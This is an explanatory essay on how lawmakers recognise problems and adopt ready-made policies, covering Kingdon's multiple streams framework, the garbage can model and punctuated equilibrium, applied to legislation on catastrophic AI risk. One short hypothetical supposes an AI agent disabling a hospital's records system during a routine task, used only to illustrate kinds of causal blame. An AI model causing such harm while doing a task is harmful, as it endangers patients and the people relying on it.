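# Problem Recognition and Ready-Made Policy in the Politics of Catastrophic AI Risk

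## What does it mean for lawmakers to recognise a problem?

Problem recognition is the step at which policymakers come to treat a condition as something government should act on. It is an early step in lawmaking, and political scientists have argued for decades over whether it has to be the first. Lawmakers may decide what is wrong and then design a remedy. They may also take up a remedy that somebody drafted years before, perhaps for another danger, because an accident or an election has given it a chance. Béland and Howlett, in *How Solutions Chase Problems*, described whether the problem or the remedy comes first as an unresolved question in their field.

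Whether lawmakers must agree on a problem before they adopt a policy matters most for dangers that no country has lived through. Some researchers and politicians fear that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, could cause a catastrophe. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws partly in response to that fear, but the US Congress has not. If agreement has to come first, people who want a federal law should spend their time getting legislators to agree on what the danger is. If it doesn't, having a finished bill ready at the right time may matter more.

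### Conditions, problems and attention

John Kingdon, the American political scientist whose 1984 book on agenda setting shaped the field, held that a condition becomes a political problem when people come to believe that they should do something about it. *Framing the Problem* (Knaggård, 2013) builds on that definition. Many bad conditions never become problems in this sense, because people can lack that belief however bad the condition is. Teaching material from the Open University gives the example of homelessness, which people are unlikely to think calls for public action if they put it down to choice or misfortune.

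*AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019), an early attempt to apply theories of policymaking to catastrophic AI risk, lists three requirements for a condition to be recognised as a problem. The public must find the condition intolerable, government must be able to do something about it, and people must generally accept it as government's business. Scientific data alone will not meet these requirements. *Framing Environmental Health Decision-Making*, which deals with the combined burden of many environmental hazards, draws on social scientists who argue that objective information does not automatically bring a hazard to public attention. Much depends on whether people calling for action portray the hazard in a way that gets decision-makers' attention.

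Officials can also pay serious attention to only a limited set of subjects at a time, which political scientists call the agenda. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, asks why some problems reach the agenda and others do not, and, separately, why governments never adopt some of the policies that do reach it. Part of the answer is that officials can take a problem seriously without agreeing to the solutions proposed for it. In 1990 a protest over housing in Israel, the "tents movement", kept housing on the national agenda for a few months. According to *Agenda setting and problem definition*, the movement had no influence on what the government then did about housing. Officials had accepted that the issue was legitimate without accepting the protesters' demands.

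People can also come to agree about a problem that gets little attention. In a study of Swedish and international climate policy from 1975 to 2007, Knaggård counts an understanding of a problem as successful once people inside the political system take it as given. That can happen among junior civil servants well before any minister takes an interest.

"Everyone agrees that AI is a problem" could describe three different situations. People may agree only that the subject needs attention. They may share a problem definition, which is an account of what the harm is, what causes it and who is responsible. Or they may agree on what to do.

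None of these levels guarantees another. In the climate case, the shared definition was that human emissions were causing the problem and should fall, but it didn't specify how. Some of its promoters deliberately avoided recommending policies. In the case of California's gun violence restraining order law, the cause itself was disputed. *The origins of California's gun violence restraining order law* describes how media coverage of mass shootings focused on mental illness, while the law's promoters worked to define the problem as one of behaviour. This dispute mattered because, when several causes are under discussion, defenders of existing gun policy can steer the discussion towards mental health care.

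People can even agree on a remedy and little else. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends something close to this for AI, an "incompletely theorized agreement" in which two research communities would cooperate on policy despite their unresolved disagreements.

### Causal stories

Much of the argument over how to define a problem is about its cause. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) treat a large part of agenda setting as persuasion because the same condition can be defined in many ways. Tobacco, for example, can be defined as a valuable crop or as an epidemic. Events, media and powerful people can shift attention to one definition at the expense of the others.

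The best-known account of such arguments is Deborah Stone's *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (2022), first published in 1989. A causal story attributes a harm to a kind of cause, and so to someone or to no one. Stone distinguishes four kinds. An accidental cause is fate or nature, such as a hurricane. An intentional cause is a person or group that knowingly did harm; the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives the example of cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of what cigarettes did. A cause is inadvertent when the harm is an unintended result of something people did for other reasons, which includes negligence. A mechanical cause works through something with no will of its own, or through people who act as if they had none, such as an official who applies a rule to the letter.

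Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, knocks out a hospital's records system while doing a routine job for somebody else. If this was an accident, it calls for repairs and sympathy. If the cause was negligence, such as a developer skimping on testing, the obvious remedy is a duty to test. If somebody intended it, the police have a criminal to find and may need no new law. If the cause was mechanical, meaning the agent did just what its training had shaped it to do, the people who trained it are responsible.

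Which of these sounds right will depend partly on what the listener takes an AI system to be. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) found that people's ideas of AI range from a conventional software tool to a humanlike coworker or companion. If a tool is faulty, its maker is the obvious one to blame, but the maker's responsibility is much less clear when the AI is seen as a coworker who misbehaved. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a framework for studying AI governance, uses Stone's work to explain why some actors and harms get into AI policy earlier than others. A harm with a known victim and an obvious culprit has an advantage over a projected catastrophe.

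However, lawmakers do not always adopt the policy that the prevailing explanation of a problem would suggest. *Measles, Media and Memory* traces how journalists in two newspapers explained the persistence of measles after a vaccine arrived. At first they treated the disease as an accident of nature that vaccination could now prevent. Later they blamed people who did not understand vaccination and politicians who cut budgets without seeing the consequences, and then people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone had linked inadvertent causes with liberal explanations and intentional causes with conservative ones, so the coverage was moving in a conservative direction. Vaccination policy moved the other way, towards a larger federal role, although one disease and two newspapers are limited evidence.

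### The textbook order and its rival

In the textbook account, policymakers define a problem, design a solution and then adopt it. Béland and Howlett trace this sequence to the political scientist Harold Lasswell and others in the 1950s and 1960s, and say it is still the orthodox view. Perry and Uuk use a longer version, with stages for problem identification, agenda setting, formulation, adoption, implementation and evaluation. Governments often draw the sequence as a circle. In *What does policymaking look like?* (2023), a set of slides on a British government site, Cairney says these diagrams may show what policymakers do, what they need to do, what they would like to do, or what they would like you to think they do. He adds that academic studies of policy describe a messier reality.

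There is still a good argument for the textbook order, because lawmakers cannot know whether a given design meets the need until they have defined the problem. Perry and Uuk give the example of disabled people who cannot use public transport. A city can buy some special vans if this is a transport problem, but if it is a civil rights problem, vans are not enough and the city has to make costly changes to its buses and subways so that everyone has equal access.

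But Kingdon observed that "advocacy of solutions often precedes the highlighting of problems to which they are attached," a line that Béland and Howlett quote. They explain that some people are committed to a particular policy instrument, whatever problem it may end up serving. They borrow the term "instrument constituency" for a network of consultants, administrators, academics and others who develop and promote one such instrument. Members of these networks maintain the instrument and look for a use for it without waiting for a problem to be defined. Earlier researchers had found such networks behind European emissions trading, a system in which firms buy and sell permits to pollute.

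How often this happens is less certain. Béland and Howlett concede that evidence for instrument constituencies was limited when they wrote, and that the main studies covered emissions trading and conservation credits. They use their own cases, from social insurance and pensions, to show that such networks exist in other fields, but make no strict causal argument from them. *The patient as a policy problem*, which is about health care, makes the broader claim that people often construct a policy problem before they have formulated goals, or after they have identified a solution.

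The economist and political scientist Charles Lindblom took a position between these two in 1959, arguing that policymakers weigh ends and means at much the same time. *Causation in Policy Science* likewise treats agenda setting, policy formation and implementation as activities that keep altering one another. If that is right, for some laws neither the problem nor the proposal will clearly have come first. Dates can distinguish the textbook sequence from its rival only when the problem and the proposal are fairly far apart in time.

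### Why a new catastrophic risk is a hard case

Kingdon described three ways officials come to notice conditions: indicators, which are routinely measured numbers; focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that draw public and official attention to a danger at the same time; and feedback from existing programmes. All three work badly for anticipatory problems, which people expect to cause harm but which have not yet done so on a large scale.

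There are no past AI catastrophes to count. Perry and Uuk suggest the rate of technological progress or the spread of autonomous weapons as possible indicators. These can be measured, but they only show how capable or common the technology is. To treat them as evidence of catastrophic risk, a legislator has to accept a disputed theory about how they lead to disaster. Legislators also get little feedback on programmes meant to prevent catastrophes, because no one can tell whether a programme works until there has been some reason to think a catastrophe was coming.

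Focusing events raise a more serious difficulty, because the worst event that people fear from AI might leave nobody able to apply its lessons. Legislators can learn from road deaths that seat belts are needed because they are still there to pass the law. Smaller AI incidents may also prompt lawmakers to act. *Bridging the Gap* observes that high-profile cases of algorithmic discrimination, opacity and surveillance have already shifted AI policy, as with the resistance to a discriminatory algorithm in British visa decisions. But those harms were of a different kind, and a law that addresses them may do nothing about catastrophe.

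Experts disagree about what to do. By 2019, the proposals that Perry and Uuk surveyed included a complete moratorium on research into artificial general intelligence, a treaty, and a worldwide surveillance regime for rogue projects. One author wanted the United States to speed up research on friendly AI. Another thought that ordinary liability law, with research concentrated in large and visible companies, would already provide some of the right incentives, at least for narrower systems. *Method, Mind, and Morality* finds that whether to slow or speed up AI development is still one of the main divisions in how people think about the technology.

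Catastrophic AI risk is a problem for the textbook sequence, in which lawmakers recognise a problem and then look for a remedy, because lawmakers who wait for evidence that would convince everyone may not get it until the catastrophe happens. It is also a problem for the rival account, in which the remedy exists first. A ready remedy for a new danger was usually designed for an old danger, and nobody has tried it on the new one. With ordinary risks, a legislature can adopt a policy that fits poorly and correct it with experience, but it cannot count on that if the first serious failure is also the worst. In addition, several of the AI proposals of 2019 were ideas for a policy and still needed much work before a committee could vote on them as bills.

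### Three hypotheses and a test

The definition-first hypothesis is that a legislature acts on a new danger only after enough of its members agree on what the harm is and what causes it. The ready-solution hypothesis is that people who already have a proposal draw attention to a problem to get the proposal adopted. The separate-development hypothesis is that problems, proposals and politics each develop at their own pace, and a law passes when somebody joins them during a short favourable period. The literature calls this joining "coupling" and the period a "policy window".

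Loose definitions would decide the contest in advance. If the agenda consists of conditions that officials regard as problems, then every law has some problem recognition behind it and the definition-first view can never lose. The way round this is to record four facts about each law separately:

- When a worked-out proposal existed. It has to specify who must do what and who enforces it; a general call for regulation does not count.
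- When attention rose, by something datable such as hearings, bills or news coverage. The cause of the rise matters as well: it may be an event, a campaign, a change in the public understanding of the issue (its policy image) or a move to a different institution (a new venue).
- How far the enacting coalition agreed on harm and cause. Speeches and reports from before the vote are better evidence than the law's preamble, where drafters have every reason to smooth over differences.
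- What changed in politics just before passage, such as an election, a new committee chair or an industry that dropped its opposition.

The hypotheses lead one to expect different things.

| Hypothesis | Worked-out proposal | Rise in attention | Agreement on harm and cause | Politics just before passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition first | Follows agreement | Comes before the proposal | High before drafting begins | No particular change needed |
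| Ready solution | Exists before attention rises | Advocates of the proposal bring it about | Low, or built to fit the remedy | May help the advocates, but their campaign does most of the work |
| Separate development | Exists beforehand, for its own reasons | Has causes unconnected with the proposal | Enough to make the proposal look like an answer | A clear change opens the way |

A law that passed while its supporters held incompatible views of the harm or its cause would refute the definition-first hypothesis. One well-documented case would be enough, because the hypothesis is that lawmakers must agree on the problem before they pass a law. Such a case would not refute the weaker claim that agreement makes a law better or more likely to pass. An old draft of the law is not enough to refute the hypothesis, because legislators may have agreed on the problem later and rewritten the draft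 to fit.

The ready-solution hypothesis fails in a case where attention rose without help from people who had a proposal to promote, and lawmakers then designed the remedy from scratch. It also does badly where advocates campaigned for years without effect until something outside their control happened. A case would count against separate development if a single group defined the problem, wrote the bill and assembled the majority in one continuous effort, or if the law passed with politics unchanged. This last hypothesis is the hardest to refute because something is always changing in politics, so a change should count only if it altered the position of somebody who could have blocked the bill.

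A test of whether ready-made drafts help produce laws has to include dangers that lawmakers neglected. Enacted laws are easy to find and well documented, but every one of them had a text, some attention and a majority by the time of the vote. Suppose a legislature acted on ten of 110 dangers, and drafts were waiting for nine of those ten and for 90 of the 100 it neglected. Then nine of the 99 dangers with a draft led to a law, as did one of the 11 without a draft. Both rates are one in eleven, so the drafts made no difference, but someone who studied only the ten laws could easily conclude that they did.

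A single law passed without prior agreement can still refute the claim that agreement must come first. But finding out whether ready drafts, public attention or a change of government make a law more likely also requires looking at the bills that died and the protests that, like the Israeli one, got attention and nothing else. Some of these failures are only delays. A bill stuck in Congress in December 2026 expires when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, but its sponsors can reintroduce it in the next one, so it is weaker evidence than a proposal whose supporters have given up.

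## How does the multiple streams framework explain which proposals become law?

The separate-development hypothesis comes from John Kingdon's theory of policy change, the multiple streams framework. Kingdon adapted the theory from a 1972 model of how universities make decisions, including its claim that solutions can exist before the problems they solve.

### The garbage can model

In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) tried to explain how an organisation makes decisions when its goals are inconsistent, its members do not fully understand how it works, and people drift in and out of its decisions. They called such organisations "organized anarchies" and used universities as their main example.

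In their account, four streams flow through an organised anarchy. Problems are whatever worries people inside or outside it, from pay to ideology. Solutions are things people have already produced; a computer, they wrote, is "an answer actively looking for a question". Participants come and go, depending on other demands on their time. Choice opportunities are occasions when people expect a decision, such as hiring somebody or signing a contract. Each works like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time, so the outcome depends a good deal on timing.

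Cohen and colleagues simulated part of this account on a computer. Each run lasted 20 periods and had ten decision makers, ten choices and 20 problems, with one choice and two problems arriving in each of the first ten periods. The decision makers had a fixed supply of energy, and they completed a choice once they had put enough energy into it to cover all the problems attached to it at that moment. In every period, each decision maker worked on the available choice closest to completion, and the problems moved towards the choices closest to completion too. The researchers varied the workload, which problems could reach which choices, who could take part in which choices, and how energy was spread among the decision makers. Three settings for each of these, combined with four arrival orders, gave 324 situations.

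The simulated organisations made decisions in three ways. In a decision by resolution, people work on the problems attached to a choice until they have solved them. In a decision by oversight, they make the choice quickly while the problems are attached to something else. In a decision by flight, the problems move to a more attractive choice, and people can then make the old choice without solving anything. Suppose ten decision makers with equal energy all work on one choice with two problems attached. Under the heaviest workload, the problems need 6.6 units of effective energy, and the group can supply 3.3 in each period. If both problems move elsewhere after one period, the group can make the choice at once, but both problems remain unsolved.

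On average, the organisations made nine of their ten choices and left 12.3 of the 20 problems unsolved. Only 40% of the choices they made resolved any problem. A shortage of energy does not fully explain this, because even under the lightest workload, when they had three times the energy needed to solve everything, they made 45% of their choices by flight or oversight. Choices resolved problems most often, 58% of the time, when each problem could attach to only one choice. In organisations with a hierarchy, important choices were less likely to resolve problems than unimportant ones.

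This is good evidence that an organisation following such rules can go on making decisions without solving much. It is much weaker evidence that solutions come first, because the program contained no individual solutions waiting for a problem. Cohen and colleagues represented the whole supply of solutions by a single number, which they held at 0.6 throughout their main runs. Glynn, Greve and Rao (2020), in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making*, observe that people often invoke the garbage can account but rarely study it. They rebuilt the model so that problems, people and solutions arrive in queues and meet at random. Neither model used records of real laws, so Kingdon's claim about ready-made proposals in government must rest on other evidence.

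### Kingdon's three streams

According to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, Kingdon's evidence came from interviews with more than 240 people involved in US federal policymaking, mainly in health and transport. Both fields had large existing programmes and specialists who had worked on them for years, so Kingdon's respondents could draw on decades of old proposals, which people working on a new technology may not have.

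He reduced the four streams to three. The problem stream contains the conditions that policymakers or people around them regard as problems. In *From policy theory to application*, Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis collected examples of how researchers have identified the indicators, focusing events and feedback that bring these conditions to policymakers' attention. One study treated a change in a housing affordability index as an indicator. Examples of focusing events include floods, the obesity-related health problems of leading politicians, and Knut, a polar bear born in the Berlin Zoo who became a symbol of global warming.

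The policy stream contains proposals and the specialists who work on them: civil servants, academics, consultants and people from interest groups. Kingdon compared it to a "primeval soup" in which ideas circulate, specialists criticise and recombine them, and most of them disappear. He called the slow process of getting other people used to an idea "softening up". To survive, a proposal has to be technically feasible, fit the values of the people who will judge it, have a tolerable cost and have some chance of being accepted by decision-makers. In Herweg and colleagues' version of the framework, the policy stream is ready when at least one proposal meets these criteria. A proposal can meet them before specialists have settled what the problem is, although it's hard to judge feasibility without some idea of what the proposal is supposed to do.

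The politics stream consists of the national mood, interest group activity, and the people in government and parliament, including turnover among them. The national mood refers to a large number of people in the country thinking along similar lines. It affects policy through politicians' perception of it, which can be wrong. In a study of German labour market reforms, Reimut Zohlnhöfer used memoirs to show that key politicians had misjudged the mood. Herweg and colleagues give government and parliament more weight than the other two elements because those bodies must adopt the law.

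### How the streams come together

A policy window can open in the problem stream when an indicator worsens, feedback shows that a programme is failing, or a focusing event occurs. Herweg and colleagues add that policymakers must also regard the issue as relevant, which is much more likely if it threatens their re-election. Gerhard Schröder's German government had promised to reduce unemployment to a specific number, but it took up the issue only half a year before the next scheduled election. Zohlnhöfer cites statements by Peter Hartz, whose commission worked out the reforms, to argue that Schröder believed his re-election depended on them.

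A window can also open in the politics stream, after an election, a change of minister or a shift in the national mood. Kingdon found that interest groups spend most of their effort blocking or changing proposals already on the agenda, so in this account they do not open windows. Windows do not open in the policy stream either. If that is right, improving a bill will not create an opportunity to pass it, although an opportunity may be wasted if the bill is bad.

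When a policy window opens, someone still has to use it to promote a proposal. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, quotes his description of them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". They may work inside or outside government, so researchers identify them by what they do. For example, Ken Livingstone, as mayor of London, tied his re-election to the success of the congestion charge, a fee for driving in the city centre. Lisa Jackson, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave far more speeches on climate change than her predecessor had.

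Policy entrepreneurs prepare their solutions before a problem gets attention. In a passage quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, Kingdon wrote that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". They do this because a feasible proposal takes a long time to work out, and policymakers' attention often moves on before anyone could finish one. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, concludes that once attention has shifted to a problem, it is too late to start producing a solution.

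Coupling can start with a problem or a solution. In problem-led coupling, policymakers are already worried about something, and an entrepreneur persuades them that a particular proposal would deal with it. In solution-led coupling, somebody wants a policy and needs a problem to justify it. Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, expect problem-led coupling when the window opens in the problem stream, for example after a disaster. They associate solution-led coupling with windows in the politics stream. For example, a new government may arrive with policies it favours on ideological grounds when no indicator has worsened and nothing dramatic has happened.

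Problem-led coupling resembles the textbook order, but it uses a proposal that already exists. A minister might become alarmed about a problem and then pass a policy drafted ten years earlier. The draft may also look quite different once somebody attaches it to a new problem. Herweg and colleagues give the example of a cut to unemployment benefits, which is closer to conservative than to social democratic ideology. A social democratic government might accept the cut if an entrepreneur convinces it that the cut would reduce unemployment.

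Instrument constituencies are networks that promote one policy tool. They keep working on it even when no policy window is open, which makes solution-led coupling (attaching an existing solution to a new problem) more likely. An individual policy entrepreneur may retire or lose interest, but a network whose members' careers depend on a tool can offer it for one problem after another. An old proposal may therefore be available because people earn a living from it, whether or not it suits the new problem.

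Kingdon said less about people who promote a problem without a remedy. Åsa Knaggård added them to the framework in 2015 as "problem brokers", who frame a condition as a public problem and try to get policymakers to agree. The scientists and officials in her climate research who avoided recommending policies fit this description. Proposals can wait years for a problem, and if brokers are common, a problem definition can also spread through government for years with no proposal attached.

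A proposal can also reach the agenda without becoming law. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis note in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that Kingdon developed the framework to explain agenda setting, and that other researchers later extended it to decision-making, implementation and the ending of policies. The extended version has two windows. An agenda window is a chance to get officials to consider a proposal seriously, and a decision window is a chance to turn a proposal they are already considering into law.

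A proposal needs much less support in the agenda window than it does to become law. According to Herweg and colleagues, it is enough at that stage for a minister or an influential member of parliament to back the proposal and be willing to put together a majority later. They call this backer a political entrepreneur and the person who developed the proposal a policy entrepreneur, though one person can be both. The backer then has to win over everyone whose vote is needed, and many proposals that reach the agenda fail at this point. Evidence that ready proposals reach the agenda therefore doesn't show that they become law.

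### How much agreement is necessary?

The framework does not require lawmakers to agree on what the problem is. For Herweg and colleagues, the problem stream is ready when an indicator, an event or feedback has drawn policymakers' attention to a condition and at least one broker has managed to frame it as a problem. Researchers should show that policymakers knew of the condition and thought they had to deal with it politically, but they do not have to show that policymakers agreed on its cause.

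Kingdon expected an "emerging consensus" among specialists about which proposals were worth taking seriously. Legislators with incompatible accounts of a danger could still vote for the same bill if specialists had settled on it as workable and somebody had found each legislator a reason to support it. This fits the framework's starting assumption, which DeLeo and colleagues describe as ambiguity, that there is more than one way to think about the same problem. Ambiguity is different from a lack of facts. Two legislators can read the same report on a chemical spill and one may blame the company while the other blames the regulator, and a longer report may not lead them to agree.

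The framework therefore conflicts with at least the strict form of the definition-first hypothesis, though it is compatible with the idea that agreeing on a definition helps. A shared definition might make it easier to assemble a majority in the decision window, where votes matter. Kingdon said little about that stage in his original theory.

Some recognition of a problem is still necessary, although it can be weak in solution-led coupling. Hemesath and Wenzelburger note that politicians in such cases may attach a policy to a problem that nobody considers particularly pressing. This is one reason to treat the framework and the ready-solution hypothesis as overlapping. In both, advocates of a policy can look for a problem for it to solve. The two accounts differ on whether advocates can create their own opportunity or must wait for an event they do not control, such as an election.

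### Has anyone tested it?

The framework is widely used. In 2016 Michael Jones and colleagues published a review of more than 300 peer-reviewed articles that had applied it between 2000 and 2013, during which the yearly number rose from 11 to 41. They also found a serious weakness in this research, because researchers used the same terms without shared definitions. If one researcher uses "window" to mean an election and another uses it to mean any moment when a law seemed possible, little can be learned from combining their findings.

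DeLeo and colleagues repeated the count for 2014 to 2022 and found 3,459 articles that cited Kingdon's book or the standard chapters on the framework. Most only mentioned the theory in passing, and 334 applied it. Of these, 261 used the framework by itself to explain a case or topic, and 73 combined it with other theories. The applications covered 66 countries. Health made up 27% of them, governance 25% and the environment 13%. The figures show that researchers in many places find the framework useful for describing what happened, which is a much lower standard than passing a test of its hypotheses. Herweg and colleagues, among its leading supporters, say that most scholars who apply the framework do not test them.

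Testing the framework on larger numbers of cases is difficult because researchers have to turn Kingdon's metaphors into data. Rick Travis and Nikolaos Zahariadis tried this in 2002 with US foreign aid. They assumed that Democrats were more inclined than Republicans to spend money on aid, so they measured the politics stream by which party held the presidency and which had a Senate majority. These measures are easy to check, but they leave out the national mood and interest groups. Even a strong statistical link between party control and aid spending would support Kingdon's theory no more than the simpler theory that parties matter.

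In 2017, Nils Bandelow and colleagues studied health policy using qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome across a moderate number of cases. They used Kingdon's framework together with a rival theory about competing coalitions, and concluded that learning by policymakers was necessary for major change but not sufficient. Learning is not one of Kingdon's streams, so this result does little to confirm his framework, but it does count against any version of it in which timing and salesmanship alone can produce major change.

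Comparing a failure with a later success on the same subject may be more useful. Michael Münter did this for devolution in Britain, the transfer of powers from the central government to Scotland and Wales. An attempt failed in the late 1970s before another succeeded in the late 1990s. Münter had to piece together the 1970s proposals from government papers, party commission reports and bills. By the 1990s, supporters of Scottish devolution had gathered in one body, the Scottish Constitutional Convention, which produced a final report. The policy stream seems to have become ready by then. But a new government with a large majority also took office in 1997, so we cannot tell from these two cases whether the better-prepared proposal or the election made the difference.

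### Could any case prove it wrong?

Critics say that the framework can explain any law once the law has passed. A researcher who knows when a law passed can search the previous year for an event and call it the window. If even a polar bear cub can be a focusing event, most years probably contain one. Cairney and Zahariadis warned in 2016 that the framework can serve as a "deus ex machina in ex-post argumentation". In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney calls the flexibility of the framework's concepts both the reason for its popularity and its weakness.

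Nicole Herweg, Nikolaos Zahariadis and Reimut Zohlnhöfer replied by restating the framework as hypotheses. The central one is that a change in the agenda becomes more likely if a policy window opens, the streams are ready for coupling and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. Another is that a proposal that fails the survival criteria is much less likely to reach the agenda. They also expect entirely new ideas to do better where the specialists in a field are less closely connected. They list what researchers should observe for each part of the central hypothesis, and urge them to look for windows that opened but led to no change.

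These hypotheses could turn out to be false. If legislatures regularly took up proposals that specialists had judged unworkable or far too expensive, that would count against the claim about survival criteria. If proposals reached the agenda just as often without a window as with one, the central hypothesis would fail. Because that hypothesis is only about what becomes more likely, a single counterexample cannot refute it. Researchers need to compare similar proposals, some of which had a window and some of which didn't.

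The reply leaves two weaknesses. First, the conditions overlap. A worsening indicator helps both to make the problem stream ready and to open the window, so a single fact can count towards two of the three conditions. Second, the evidence that the politics stream is ready can be circular. Herweg and colleagues treat a powerful backer's willingness to invest effort in a proposal as a sign of readiness, because such a person probably believes that it could pass. That is reasonable if researchers identify the backer before they know the outcome. If they find the backer by looking at who sponsored a successful law, their evidence of readiness depends on the law having passed.

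The four-fact test reduces the problem but does not remove it. The dates of a draft and of a rise in attention do not depend on whether the law passed, but deciding whether a political change affected somebody who could have blocked the bill still requires some judgement.

### When no workable proposal exists

Kingdon's theory works best where specialists have had time to develop proposals. Hemesath and Wenzelburger argue that it neglects situations in which nobody knows enough to develop them. Kingdon described policymakers who have too much information and too many ways to interpret it, which Hemesath and Wenzelburger call interpretative ambiguity. When a phenomenon is new, policymakers may instead face epistemic ambiguity, in which they have too little information to say what the problem is, or even which data to collect.

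Their example is a coastal city where the sea suddenly rises. At first nobody knows whether the rise is temporary, which neighbourhoods it will affect or what caused it. Officials have to decide what to measure before they can discuss what to do. Once they have measurements, people argue about whether the data are reliable and whether to build sea walls or restrict housing. Kingdon's framework suits this later argument well but is less useful for the period before it.

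Although more research can reduce epistemic ambiguity, it cannot remove what the literature calls deep or ontological uncertainty, which comes from the unpredictability of complex systems. Even with excellent measurements, city officials could not predict everything that the sea, the housing market and residents would do.

When specialists know very little about a danger, they cannot properly apply two of the survival criteria, technical feasibility and cost, because they do not understand what a remedy has to prevent. In the first weeks of COVID-19, for example, experts were trying to recommend measures against a virus whose death rate they did not know. People can still judge whether a measure seems morally acceptable and whether the public would support it, so Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect these considerations to count for more.

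Lawmakers in this position may wait. If an event or a trusted expert has created enough pressure, they may adopt what Hemesath and Wenzelburger call an "ad-hoc solution", a temporary measure based on a rule of thumb. One such rule is the precautionary principle, under which a government restricts something until evidence shows that it is safe. Hemesath and Wenzelburger cite Europe's moratorium on genetically modified organisms as an example of precaution without firm evidence. Another rule is to guard against the worst outcome, however unlikely. Lawmakers can also copy a measure from another country or another field, or pass something mainly symbolic.

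They also expect problem brokers to become more influential when evidence is scarce, because the public wants an explanation and few facts are available to contradict one. An expert's reputation can then take the place of data. A broker may not even need to say what the danger is, since it can be enough to argue that the uncertainty is itself too dangerous to ignore. Solution-led coupling should become rarer, because a new government has little reason to spend effort on an issue that nobody understands and that might embarrass it.

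Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect opinions to converge somewhat at first as evidence accumulates, and conflict to grow later. Each side would use better data to support its own interpretation, interest groups would work out who stands to gain or lose, and far-reaching measures would become harder to pass. If they are right, advocates who postpone a bill until the evidence produces a consensus may face better-organised opponents instead.

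Hemesath and Wenzelburger say their mechanisms and revised hypotheses still need empirical testing. They suggest measuring epistemic ambiguity by expert disagreement, missing data or the newness of a phenomenon. Expert disagreement is a doubtful measure, because by their own account it should also be common later, when plenty of data exist.

Borrowing a precautionary rule from another field also departs less from Kingdon than it seems to, because the rule existed before the new problem did and its supporters may have been waiting for a chance to extend it. But lawmakers still lack a version worked out for the new danger. "No release until proven safe" does not specify who has to prove what, to whom, or by which method. If lawmakers fill in those details after an alarming event, without agreeing on what the danger is, their law fits neither the definition-first hypothesis nor the ready-solution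 hypothesis very well.

This means that people who want a law on a new danger need a finished bill less than Kingdon's theory suggests. A general rule that politicians find acceptable may be enough to get a law passed. But specialists will not have spent years looking for the rule's faults, so lawmakers may find out only afterwards whether it works.

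## How does punctuated equilibrium theory explain sudden bursts of lawmaking?

Kingdon's framework mainly explains which proposal passes once a policy window opens. It explains less well why a legislature can leave a subject almost untouched for a decade and then rewrite the whole policy at once. The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones took up that question in the early 1990s. In their punctuated equilibrium theory, the same institutions produce both long periods of stable policy and the bursts of change that interrupt them.

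*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen 2003) describes a clear example, US Social Security. After major amendments in 1939, Congress made only two very minor changes to the programme before 1950, although Presidents Roosevelt and Truman urged reform, advisory commissions recommended it, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. In August 1950, Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77% and covered far more people. Inflation-adjusted spending, which had grown by 3% the year before, grew by 25% and then 37% in the next two years. Proposals were available throughout, so their existence cannot explain why Congress acted in 1950 and not in 1941.

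### How neglect turns into overreaction

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, argue that agencies, lobbyists, journalists and academics keep supplying American policymakers with far more information than they have the attention to use. Congress and the president can deal with only a few prominent subjects at a time, so they leave the others to small groups of specialists, which Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call subsystems. These groups include officials, members of the relevant committees and interested outsiders. Policy can advance on thousands of subjects at once this way, but usually in small steps, because the specialists bargain among themselves and few other people are watching.

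Baumgartner and Jones call a subsystem dominated by a single interest a policy monopoly. Such a monopoly depends on an institution with clear responsibility for the subject and on a favourable policy image, the mixture of facts and emotional tone through which most people understand an issue. As long as outsiders accept the image, they have little reason to interfere. The specialists also tend to dismiss information that doesn't fit. In Jones and Baumgartner's example, the people in charge of pesticide policy once ignored environmental damage because they were trying to increase farm production.

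A problem can therefore get worse for years without any response. Politicians outside the subsystem step in only when concern passes some threshold. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues stress in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (2009) that this threshold changes. It is higher during a war or an economic crisis, when officials are busy, and lower when they are already working on something related. So nobody can predict, for example, what poverty rate will make a government act.

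Once an issue passes the threshold, politicians often try to make up for past inaction. Changes in its image and venue (the institution with authority to decide the issue) then reinforce each other. Suppose an agriculture committee has treated a pesticide as a farming aid, but critics persuade some people that it is a health hazard. A health committee then has a reason to hold hearings. The hearings produce news stories, which spread the new image and give a court or a state legislature a reason to get involved. Each newcomer is likely to want change, because anyone content with the old policy had no need to join in.

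US crime policy went through a similar burst in the late 1960s. Press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings all rose at about the same time, while riots broke out in many cities. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say it is impossible to tell which of the three rises was the primary cause.

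But changing the venue is risky. Virginie Guiraudon's research on European immigration policy, which the same essays discuss, found that immigrant-rights groups won cases in national courts, but their opponents then went to the European Union and weakened those victories.

### Why friction makes bursts larger

Friction is whatever makes a decision hard to reach, such as the need for two chambers and a president to agree. Suppose pressure for a policy change grows by one unit a year. A government that acts whenever the pressure reaches two will make five changes of size two in ten years. If it can't act until the pressure reaches five, it will make two changes of size five. Policy moves as far in both cases, but friction makes the changes rarer and bigger.

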